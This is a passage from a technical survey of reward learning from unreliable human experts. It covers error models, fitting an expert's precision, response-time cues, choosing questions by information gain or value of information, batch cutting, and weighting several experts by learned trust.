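Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing the precision too low rather than too high. They argue that this is safe with a perfect expert, because her true reward is a best fit at any assumed precision. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim fails in the running example, where three correct answers in favour of the fairs give an estimate of 1 for fair instead of 0.7. With four answers in the same example, a low guess of 1 for the precision gave an estimate of 0.95 for fair and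 led to a wrong choice. The simulations support the advice better than the proof does.

This result also seems to conflict with *Programming by Feedback*, where underrating the expert led to more mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues chose the questions at random in these tests, so assuming a low precision could not make the questions worse, whereas Akrour and colleagues' agent chose its own. Underrating the expert does less harm when the questions are already fixed than when they depend on what the agent has learned.

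Fitting the precision can help even when the expert's errors are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted experts, who undervalue later rewards, and experts who consider only the most intense moments. For both, a fitted precision worked better than the default. It did not help with over-optimistic experts, who expect good outcomes to be more likely than they are. Even where it helped, an agent that knew the exact bias often did far better. A lower precision makes the agent rely less on biased answers, but does not indicate in which direction to correct them.

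Their test with real people had only seven participants, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting the precision improved what the agent learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking experts the same question twice measures their consistency without requiring known answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was low when they had first rated one response only "slightly better", so the study tested its models only on comparisons rated "much better".

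Suppose every question is equally hard and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the other. The two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 68% between an expert's repeated answers gives either p = 0.8 or p = 0.2, because an expert who is wrong 80% of the time repeats herself as often as one who is right 80% of the time. Akrour and colleagues state that their agent cannot distinguish whether an expert's preferences serve her goal or are merely consistent.

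An expert who answers the same question differently three days later may only have changed her mind. A shorter gap makes that less likely but lets her remember her earlier answer, which makes her look more reliable than she is.

### How long the expert takes

People often answer faster when they have a stronger preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no effort to collect, and uses them to learn preferences from fewer questions. They can also help separate an expert's precision from the scale of her rewards. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Doubling the strength of the evidence and halving the threshold leaves her choice probabilities unchanged but cuts her average decision time to a quarter. Response times can therefore distinguish a careful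 expert with a mild preference from a hasty one with a strong preference, although the agent still has to choose a unit for the reward.

The difficulty is that many other things affect speed, such as how fast someone reads. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compare times only within groups of similar questions, for example those that one person answered. They rank the answers in each group from fastest to slowest and fit rewards whose differences follow that order. With two answers, where s₁ is the reward difference for the faster one and s₂ for the slower one, the agent maximises

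exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

The first factor is larger when the faster answer has the bigger difference, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of the slower answer. With s₁ = 1.7 and s₂ = 0.5, the product is 0.42, and swapping the two values lowers it to 0.17. Bradley-Terry alone would give both cases the same probability.

On simulated data with about 8% wrong answers, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. On real judgments of language model responses, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this is because the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. Asking people how strong their preference was gave a gain of 0.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.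 Agreement between several annotators gave a larger gain, of 3 points, but this requires more than one expert.

### Doubtful advice from confident people

A person who answers quickly is confident but may still be wrong. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 28 people who told a robot how to sort objects into boxes. In one task, the objects and boxes had matching colours, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure. Participants who got no feedback often gave the wrong box, and did so in a median of 1.60 seconds, faster than the median of 1.81 seconds for simpler advice such as "grasp".

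In another task, people knew that weight mattered and could see what was inside the objects. They took 2.56 seconds to respond to unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds to familiar ones. Response time indicated doubt when people had reason to doubt themselves. Facial movements were less useful because they differed slightly between familiar and unfamiliar objects but did not clearly separate certain advice from uncertain advice. The analysis also left out seven participants because the software did not work well on beards.

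Scherf and colleagues combine these behavioural cues with two other signs, and calculate trust separately for each state. An expert may be wrong about which box to use and still know that the robot should grasp an object before lifting it. Their agent takes the lowest of three scores between 0 and 1:

- Consistency is based on the last ten pieces of advice in that state. If the same advice makes up eight of the ten, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6, and at five or fewer it is zero.
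- Hindsight compares the best total reward the agent has earned after following the advice with the best and worst it has recorded for any advice.
- Behavioural cues score how quickly the person answered and how much their face moved.

In a simulated grid world where the advice in one state was always bad, consistency and hindsight were enough to handle the bad advice if it varied. If it was the same each time, the agent learned more slowly than without any advice. Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this, but only because the simulated expert usually looked unsure when she was wrong. When she looked confident while giving half of the wrong advice, the agent again did worse than without advice. The colour-sorting task suggests that this much confident wrong advice is realistic.

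Later work has looked for better cues. *Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024) combines several behavioural signals to detect uncertainty. People said they felt less observed answering a robot than answering a person, but this made no significant difference to how well the method worked.

Hindsight is the only one of these signs that can expose a consistent, confident mistake. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) uses it to correct praise and criticism of a robot's actions. Suppose total rewards so far have ranged from −10 to 90, and the best attempt that included a certain action earned 70. The action scores (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.8, so praise for it gets a trust of 0.8 and criticism a trust of 0.2. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest. The method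 was tested with three learning methods, while the share of states with correct feedback varied from none to all. With one of the three, it did at least as well as more than half of the fixed trust levels at every share.

But the robot needs a correct reward to calculate these scores, such as one from a sensor that detects whether it has grasped a cup. An agent that asks questions because it doesn't know the reward cannot use hindsight in this way, except for the parts of a task where it can measure the reward itself. For instance, it might be able to measure collisions but have to ask how much the passengers mind being late.

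### Estimating skill and reward together

If no test or sensor is available, the agent can try to infer the expert's skill from the same data it uses to infer her reward. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) consider a person steering a robot through a space with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The agent starts with a list of possible preferences and skill levels. After each demonstration, it updates the probability of every combination, as the agent of Lopes and colleagues does for rewards alone.

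A demonstration can have two explanations. If the person drives through a slow zone, she may not mind slow zones, or she may have steered badly. More demonstrations help because a preference should show up at every slow zone, whereas poor steering leads to mistakes of all kinds. The method still needs a fixed scale, so this version requires the weights of the possible preferences to add up to 1.

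In 300 simulated cases, the agent usually placed the person in the right skill group (low, medium or high) within five demonstrations, while its estimate of her preferences took about 15 to settle. Assuming the wrong skill group instead of estimating it led to losses about 100 times as large. This comparison is extreme because the assumed skill always came from a different group, for example treating a novice as highly skilled. The simulated people also followed the agent's own model of behaviour.

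The estimate depends on the list of possibilities including the expert's true preferences and skill. When it did not, the losses were about six times as large. If the list contains only random error, the agent has to explain a systematic mistake as a preference or as low skill. For example, the person who always drives through slow zones because she cannot see the signs will look like a skilled driver who doesn't care about slow zones.

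### Choosing a model for one expert

A designer can choose an error model with a short trial before the real questions begin:

1. Fix the scale of the reward, for instance by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1.
2. Write test questions with known answers, some easy and some close, that look like the real ones. Vary how similar the options look independently of how much they differ in reward.
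3. Check the easy questions for slips. If the difference is 1 and the precision is 5, two or more errors in twenty happen less than 1% of the time under the logistic model, but 71% of the time with a flip rate of 12%. If slips occur, add a flip rate to the logistic model. Use the ridge model only if there is a difference so large that the expert could never get it wrong.
4. Look for features that the errors have in common. If the expert misses small details, enlarge them or show the clip more slowly. If that is impossible, give those questions a higher flip rate. If she is wrong more often than right on them, reverse her answers or ask someone else.
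5. Estimate the precision from the close questions and keep a range of plausible values. Use the lower end for a fixed set of questions. If the agent will choose its own questions, try both ends in simulation first.
6. Repeat some test questions during the real session, since an expert who starts out careful may get tired.

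## Choosing questions for an expert who may err

If every answer is correct, the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half. But the two options in such a question are often nearly equal in value, which is when a noisy expert makes most of her mistakes. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The right speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, so the robot halves the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference few people could see.

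### What a doubtful answer is worth

An agent with an error model can score a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Let p be the chance that the expert picks the first option if a particular reward is the true one. Then

information gain = H(average p) − average H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The averages run over all rewards still possible, weighted by their probabilities. H measures uncertainty about a two-way choice in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for even odds. H(average p) is the agent's uncertainty about what the expert will say. Average H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew her reward, and comes only from her inconsistency. For a reliable expert, average H(p) is zero, so the best question is one whose two answers seem equally likely to the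 agent.

Suppose again that bad is worth 0 and good is worth 1, and the expert's precision is 5. The agent thinks fair is equally likely to be worth 0.2, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.7. It can ask the expert to compare five fairs with three goods plus two bads (the three-goods question) or with two goods plus three bads (the two-goods question).

| | Three-goods question | Two-goods question |
|---|---|---|
| How it splits the four values | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
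| Average chance of a wrong answer | 13% | 0.8% |
| Agent's uncertainty about the answer | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Expert's own uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Information gain | 0.52 | 0.76 |

With a reliable expert, the three-goods question would yield 1 bit of information and the two-goods question 0.81. With this expert, the two-goods question yields more, because the even split in the three-goods question requires her to tell 0.55 from 0.65, and she often gets that comparison wrong.

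The result depends on the assumed precision. An agent that assumed her precision was 20 would expect 0.97 bits from the three-goods question and choose it. Akrour and colleagues found that underrating her also has a drawback.

Bıyık and colleagues show that an older rule called volume removal cannot distinguish the agent's uncertainty about the reward from the expert's uncertainty about her answer. For two options, its score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's average predicted probability that the expert chooses the first option. The score is highest at even odds, whichever uncertainty produces them. Two identical options therefore get the maximum score, even though the answer reveals nothing about the reward and the information gain is zero.

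*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses p(1 − p) as a shortcut for information gain, which would favour the three-goods question here. The shortcut still worked well in a simulation of estimating the values of 100 items. The paper's method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Close comparisons are hard to avoid in that task, because clear ones add nothing once the items are roughly ranked.

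### Do easy questions help in practice?

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated people for each. Questions chosen by information gain led to faster learning on all four and drew fewer wrong answers, especially early on. They then tested both rules on real people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions.

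The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. If each question carries a penalty, measured in the same units as information, the agent stops once no question is expected to add more information than its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for an agent that maximises information gain minus penalties, because earlier answers can only reduce, on average, the information a later question adds.

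Other rules can also produce easy questions without aiming for them. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) looks for two plausible rewards where acting on one would work very badly if the other were true, and shows the expert the best path for each. These paths tend to differ a lot. In a simulated driving task, the average chance of a correct answer was 94%, compared with 84% for a rule based on entropy.

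Choosing questions carefully is less certain to beat asking at random when real people answer. The user study by Bıyık and colleagues did not include random questions. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), an agent needed about 958 questions to reduce its preference error to 10% when they were random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a rule that looks ahead. Noise increased all the counts but also increased the relative advantage of choosing questions. But when *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used answers from crowd workers, no method it tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

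One likely reason is that simulated people follow the agent's error model and crowd workers do not. The crowd answers also came from many people, while the study's main method was designed for one person. Large reward models add another difficulty, because the agent can only approximate the information gain. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good the usual approximations are for deep networks.

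The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a bigger difference in reward always makes a question easier. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common. Their model of how people answer accounts for both cases, and they use it to construct questions with high information gain.

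### Letting the expert say "about equal"

An expert who has to choose between two similar options may simply guess. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "about equal", and a number δ for the smallest difference she can notice. With D for precision times the difference in reward between A and B, the chances are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − D)), P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + D)), and P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

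For the highway question, D is 2. With δ = 1, the expert picks the better option 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22%, and is wrong 5%. If she had to choose, she would be wrong 12% of the time.

An "about equal" answer is also informative because it suggests that the difference in reward is small. In the simulations, agents that used these answers learned faster on three of the four tasks than agents that threw them away. The option still helped when the agent had to estimate δ for each person.

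"About equal" and "I can't tell" are different answers. An expert who cannot see the bumpers in a dark video may still have a strong preference about collisions. If the agent treats her "can't tell" as a near tie, it learns something false, so a designer who offers both answers should model them separately. Neither answer helps when an expert has missed a collision without realising it, because she has no reason to doubt her choice.

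### Asking only when the answer matters

Information about the reward is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent from the example must choose between five fairs and a mixture of three goods and two bads. Its expected value for a fair is 0.525, so the five fairs are worth about 2.6. Without asking the expert, it would choose the mixture, which is worth 3.

If the agent asks the three-goods question, the expert has a 48% chance of picking the fairs. The agent would then value them at 3.31 and switch, for an expected improvement of 0.31. If she picks the mixture, the agent does not switch. The question is therefore worth about 0.48 × 0.31 = 0.15. The same calculation for the two-goods question gives 0.12. The two-goods question provides more information, but mostly about whether fair is worth 0.2, while the decision depends more on whether it is worth 0.55 or 0.65.

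This quantity, the expected value of information, is the average value of the action the agent would choose after hearing the answer, minus the value of the action it would choose now. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use it to decide what to ask and when. (Their printed formula takes the maximum inside the average and would always give zero, but their text defines the quantity as above.) Their agent first learns how to act under many possible rewards. Then, while acting, it keeps a probability for each reward, scores pairs of actions at every step, and asks about the highest-scoring pair only if the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent in the example would ask neither question.

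For instance, a car may be stuck behind a slower one with no room to pass on the left. An aggressive driver would overtake on the right and a cautious one would slow down, so asking the person which they prefer is useful. On an empty road, both drivers would do the same thing, so there is no need to ask.

In a study with 22 people, Myers and colleagues compared this rule with one that asks whenever the value of the best action is very uncertain and one that asks at random times. Each person supervised five simulated drives under each rule.

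| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Questions repeated in consecutive steps | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Average deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

Most questions chosen by the uncertainty rule were repeats, probably because a single answer often left the value as uncertain as before. People also agreed more strongly that the new method's questions came at important moments.

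The method assumes that the expert answers immediately, which may be impossible in city traffic. It also evaluates each question as if it were the last, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. And if wrong answers have made the agent confident in a bad action, it assigns no value to checking, like the agents in earlier sections that stopped asking too soon.

### When uncertainty reveals more

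Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that some preferences are easier to learn from uncertain decisions than from obvious ones. This seems to contradict the case for easy questions.

Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is well, and 1 − c the loss from not treating someone who is ill. To minimize the expected loss, the doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If tests always make the diagnosis certain, she treats every ill patient and no healthy one, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9. Only uncertain cases reveal how she weighs the two mistakes. If she treats at a probability of 30% but not at 20%, c must be between 0.2 and 0.3.

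To estimate c to within ε with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions, where d measures how often cases fall close to the threshold. If all probabilities are equally common, d is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better in general.

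The result assumes that the observer knows the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor saw, and that the doctor minimises expected cost. She may do so imperfectly, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data she ignores, the same number of decisions is enough. Otherwise the proof needs a further technical assumption, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

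The uncertainty in this result is about the facts, while for Bıyık and colleagues a question is hard when the expert is unsure which option she prefers. The two are connected because a patient close to the doctor's threshold is hard for her to decide on. Laidlaw and Russell can learn so much from these cases because their doctor applies her rule without random errors. A noisy doctor would make most of her mistakes in these cases, and the formula would no longer hold.

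Laidlaw and Russell analyze observed decisions, not answers to questions. An agent could instead ask the expert about hypothetical patients, much as Regan and Boutilier suggest asking about gambles, but Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a described choice differently from one they face in practice.

### When to ask again

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works if the errors are independent and the expert is right more than half the time. Five repeats were enough for the highway question, but if the difference in reward is only 0.1, an expert with the same precision of 5 must be asked more than 80 times for the majority answer to have a 99% chance of being right.

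The agent can treat repeating a question as another candidate and compare its information gain with those of new questions. Suppose the expert has answered the three-goods question by picking the fairs. Asking it again would gain 0.17 bits, while the two-goods question would gain less than 0.01, because her answer has already made 0.2 very unlikely. Doubling both lists in the three-goods question, to ten fairs against six goods plus four bads, would gain 0.36 bits. This tests the same boundary with twice the difference in reward, so it is better than a repeat as long as the longer lists don't confuse her.

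Repeating a question doesn't help when its two options are tied. If fair is worth exactly 0.6, the expert answers the three-goods question at random no matter how often the agent asks it. *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences* (2016) handles this by also asking one version slightly below the original and one slightly above. At least one of these versions must have an error rate below one half. In the example, the agent could ask the expert to compare ten fairs with five goods plus five bads, and then with seven goods plus three bads. She would get each right more than 99% of the time, which would place fair between 0.5 and 0.7.

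Repeating a question makes things worse when the expert's errors are systematic. Suppose the agent is deciding whether the shoulder is better than the early merge by 0.4 or worse by 0.4, and it asks the expert who cannot see light contact between bumpers. At a precision of 5, five answers from her favoring the early merge are about 22,000 times as likely if the shoulder is worse. The agent would do better to ask differently, for instance by describing the contact in words, which may avoid the mistake.

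### Cutting with batches of answers

Another approach is to keep asking questions that split the possibilities evenly, but to stop any single answer from ruling out a reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, do this by collecting answers in batches. Each possible reward gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with. If the agent kept only the rewards with a full set of votes, one false answer would exclude the true reward permanently, as in interactive value iteration. Instead, the designer chooses a tolerance γ, and from a batch of N answers the agent keeps every reward with at least

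(1 − γ) N votes, rounded down.

In the earlier example, the wrong answer put fair at 0.5 or less, and the three correct ones put it at 0.33 or more, 0.4 or more, and 0.6 or more. No value agrees with all four. If the agent tolerates one false answer, it keeps the values that agree with at least three, which are those from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.6 to 1. The true value, 0.7, is among them, but the agent can't yet tell which range contains it.

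Xie and colleagues use neural networks as rewards, so they cannot list every possible reward. Instead, they keep a sample of 16 networks that have passed the vote in every batch of ten answers so far. The agent asks about two clips of behaviour only if the networks disagree enough about them. At the usual setting, at least five of the 16 must prefer each clip.

They tested the method with simulated experts whose answers they flipped at random, and compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The table shows average scores over five runs. The number after each task is the score for planning with the true reward.

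| Task | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole (148.6) | Bradley-Terry | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walking (472.9) | Bradley-Terry | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up (210.1) | Bradley-Terry | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
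| | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

Batch cutting lost much less than the Bradley-Terry fit as errors increased. But the Bradley-Terry fit had no flip rate to account for random errors, so part of the gap may come from a poor error model. Batch cutting also needs many answers. With 20% errors, the runs used between 400 and 1,500, depending on the task.

In these tests, Xie and colleagues set the tolerance to the true error rate, which a designer would not normally know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% errors, a tolerance of 30% worked about as well, while a tolerance of zero did much worse. Too high a tolerance should be safe but slow, because each batch rules out fewer rewards.

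They prove that the agent never rules out the true reward, provided that no batch contains more false answers than the tolerance allows. Their simulation met this condition by flipping a set share of each batch, but a real expert's mistakes would not be spread so evenly. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two wrong answers 32% of the time. Over ten batches, the chance that at least one exceeds a tolerance of two is about 98%, and the agent never restores a reward it has ruled out. The good scores suggest that a reward close to the true one is often enough, but the guarantee is much weaker for a real person than it first appears. Their separate bound on the number of questions applies only when every answer is correct.

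### Asking about what the expert taught badly

An expert can be reliable about one part of a task and careless about another. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. An agent that starts from the expert's demonstrations would wrongly learn that distance to people hardly matters. Choosing questions by ordinary information gain corrects this error slowly, because the agent already assigns high probability to the wrong value and has to use its first questions to undo that.

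*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the demonstrations to identify what the expert taught poorly. It builds on earlier work that sorts the features of a task into three groups: well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. Statistical patterns in the demonstrations reveal the poorly taught features, and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones. The agent adjusts its starting beliefs about how much weight each feature has in the reward. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards them for the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads it to ask about them.

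The agent also tells the expert what to look at, for example by saying that it is unsure about the distance to the person. Its model of the expert's answers gives each feature its own precision, which is zero for features she has been told to ignore.

In simulation, the agent started with ten demonstrations in which one or two features were poorly taught. After five questions, the corrected beliefs gave a reward score 13.0% higher on average than standard information gain. The largest gap in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. People found the questions easier with explanations but did not clearly prefer them.

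Explanations can narrow the expert's attention too much. When only one feature was poorly taught, the simulated agents with explanations improved at first and then got worse. Their questions revealed the expert's view of that feature, but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The paper suggests widening the expert's attention as the agent learns, but leaves this to future work.

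The method also depends on correctly diagnosing which features the expert taught well. If the agent mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again. The user study avoided this problem by giving the agent the correct groups. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous, because an expert who makes the same error in every demonstration may seem to have taught that feature carefully. The agent would then keep the wrong estimate and ask about other features.

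## Combining experts and discarding wrong answers

If an expert makes the same mistake every time, it can rarely be detected from her answers alone, but comparing them with another expert's might reveal it. With several experts, an agent can estimate how reliable each one is and weight their answers accordingly, which helps most when some experts are consistently better than others. It can also discard individual answers that look wrong, whoever gave them. This helps most when every expert makes occasional mistakes.

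### Two models of an expert's reliability

As in the previous section, D is the difference in reward between options A and B times an ordinary expert's precision. For the highway question, D is 2. The logistic function is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The correctness-channel model gives expert k a probability qₖ of reporting the answer she has in mind. Otherwise, she reports the opposite:

Pₖ(A over B) = qₖ σ(D) + (1 − qₖ) σ(−D).

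This is the mixture of logistic errors and flips from the section on error models, with a separate flip rate for each person. The trust-scaled Bradley-Terry model instead multiplies D by a trust score αₖ:

Pₖ(A over B) = σ(αₖ D).

A reliable expert has q = 1 or α = 1, someone who guesses has q = 0.5 or α = 0, and a reversed expert has q = 0 or α = −1. "Reliable" has a looser meaning here than in earlier sections, because even a reliable expert makes mistakes on close comparisons.

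The models differ most on easy questions. An expert with q = 0.9 and one with α = 0.7 both answer the highway question correctly about 80% of the time. If the difference in reward is 2.5 instead of 0.4, the first expert is still wrong 10% of the time, while the second is wrong about once in 6,000 questions.

### Voting, ignoring and flipping

Suppose three experts answer the highway question, where the shoulder is really better by 0.4. Two have a precision of 5 and the third is reversed, with a precision of −5. The agent knows each expert's precision and only has to decide whether the shoulder is better or worse by 0.4. The most likely outcome is that both reliable experts pick the shoulder and the reversed one picks the merge. The last column of the table gives the agent's odds in that case.

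| What the agent does | Chance of the right conclusion | Odds in favour of the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all three answers equally | 80% | 7 to 1 |
| Gives the reversed expert zero weight | 88% | 55 to 1 |
| Flips the reversed expert's answer | 96% | 403 to 1 |

The majority vote is less accurate than a single reliable expert, who is right 88% of the time. Giving the reversed expert zero weight only raises the agent's accuracy to 88%, because the agent has to choose at random when the two remaining experts disagree. Flipping the reversed expert's answers makes them as useful as those of a third reliable expert.

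### What fixes the direction

As the first section explained, the agent cannot tell from the answers alone which experts are reversed. Trust scores of 1, 1 and −1 with the shoulder better by 0.4 fit the answers exactly as well as −1, −1 and 1 with the merge better by 0.4. The correctness-channel model has the same symmetry, since replacing every q with 1 − q and reversing the sign of the reward difference leaves the fit unchanged.

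Hosseini and colleagues prove that the exact answer probabilities determine the rewards and trust scores, apart from a constant added to every reward, a common scale and the direction. This requires that the comparisons link all the trajectories together and that the experts share enough questions whose options differ in reward. The constant is harmless, and setting the largest trust score to 1 or −1 removes the scale. Only the direction still matters, because an agent with the wrong direction will pursue what people want to avoid.

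Something other than the experts' answers must therefore determine the direction. A few questions with known answers could be enough, such as whether a crash is better than an empty road. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside information to future work and instead rely on a majority of experts being reliable.

### Learning whom to trust

The method learns one reward function shared by all experts and a trust score for each expert. It extends PEBBLE, a widely used method that trains a neural network to predict rewards from comparisons and then trains a policy on those rewards. Experts can answer different questions, so the agent does not need several opinions on the same pair of behaviors.

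With y = 1 if the expert picked A and 0 if she picked B, each answer pushes her trust score by an amount proportional to

(y − σ(αₖ D)) · D.

If an expert's trust score is 0 and D = 2, picking A gives a push of +1 and picking B gives a push of −1. A reliable expert's score therefore rises, a reversed expert's score becomes negative, and the pushes roughly cancel for an expert who guesses.

These updates go the wrong way if the learned reward is reversed. To avoid this, the method starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero everywhere. Every D is then zero, so the trust scores cannot change yet. The first change to the reward gives all the experts equal weight, so the side with more experts sets its direction.

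Hosseini and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts and a known reward, without training a policy. The table shows how many of 200 runs learned the right direction.

| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts. Starting from zero, the agent found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it failed when reversed experts were in the majority. Experts who guessed made little difference except near a tie.

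The learned trust also led to better policies. With three reliable experts and one reversed, a simulated robot arm succeeded at a sweeping task about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that knew the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE almost never succeeded. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the agent scored 533 with two reliable experts, two guessers and one reversed expert. Replacing the reversed expert with a third guesser lowered the score to 263, because the agent could learn nothing from the guesser's answers. By 3,000 comparisons, having a reversed expert instead of a third guesser no longer gave an advantage.

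On the same walking task, a version with the correctness-channel model levelled off at a score of about 850, compared with 950 for the version with trust scores. All the experts were simulated and followed the trust-scaled model, so this result does not show that trust scores suit human experts better.

The method also needs consistent experts. When a simulated expert reversed her answers only some of the time, the agent gave her little weight instead of flipping them. The expert who cannot see light contact between bumpers is harder to handle because she is right about everything else. Her trust score stays high, so her wrong answers about contact count almost in full.

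### When the minority is right

Suppose two of three experts cannot see light contact and the third can. Each answers 100 questions as hard as the highway question, and 20 of these involve contact. If the learned reward adopts the majority's view of contact, the two who miss it will agree with the reward 88% of the time. The third will agree on 88% of the other 80 questions but only 12% of the 20 about contact, or 73% overall. The agent will therefore trust her least, although only she can see light contact.

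Being outnumbered does not always have this effect. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train language models to answer multiple-choice questions using labels from several people. For a question with K options, their model of expert k is

P(label) = βₖ · (language model's probability for that label) + (1 − βₖ) / K.

Expert k answers as the language model would with probability βₖ and otherwise guesses. The method learns each βₖ along with the language model, without using any labels known to be correct.

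One experiment simulated one expert who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a four-choice science test, the trained model reached 58% accuracy, compared with 49% when trained without information about who gave each label and 60% when trained on only correct labels. The two poor experts spread their mistakes over three wrong options, so they did not consistently agree on the same wrong answer.

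Methods that decide the correct labels before training did worse than REALM. When all three experts labelled every question, REALM reached 57% on the same test and a majority vote reached 43%. The Dawid-Skene method, which alternates between estimating the correct labels and each person's pattern of mistakes, reached 19%, less than guessing. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority pulled the method's estimates towards the wrong consensus.

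Another experiment used labels from real crowd workers on comments that might contain personal attacks. It combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. REALM reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene and 84.9% for a majority vote. This selection made the differences between workers larger than usual. On a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, REALM brought no clear benefit.

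### A good ranking with poor scores

REALM ranked the simulated experts correctly in all 15 combinations of dataset and expert group, but its estimates of their reliability (β) were less consistent. On tests with at least three options, an expert who was right 90% of the time received a β between 0.81 and 0.99, while one who was right half the time received a β between 0.33 and 0.82.

On a two-choice test, an expert who was right 90% of the time received a β of only 0.28 when the other two experts were right 10% of the time. The formula gives a β of about 0.8 for this expert, because someone who guesses is right half the time. A β of 0.28 corresponds to being right 64% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that the model can hardly separate knowledge from guessing when there are only two options. Comparison queries normally have two options, so an agent that uses this method for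 them should rely on the ranking, not the scores.

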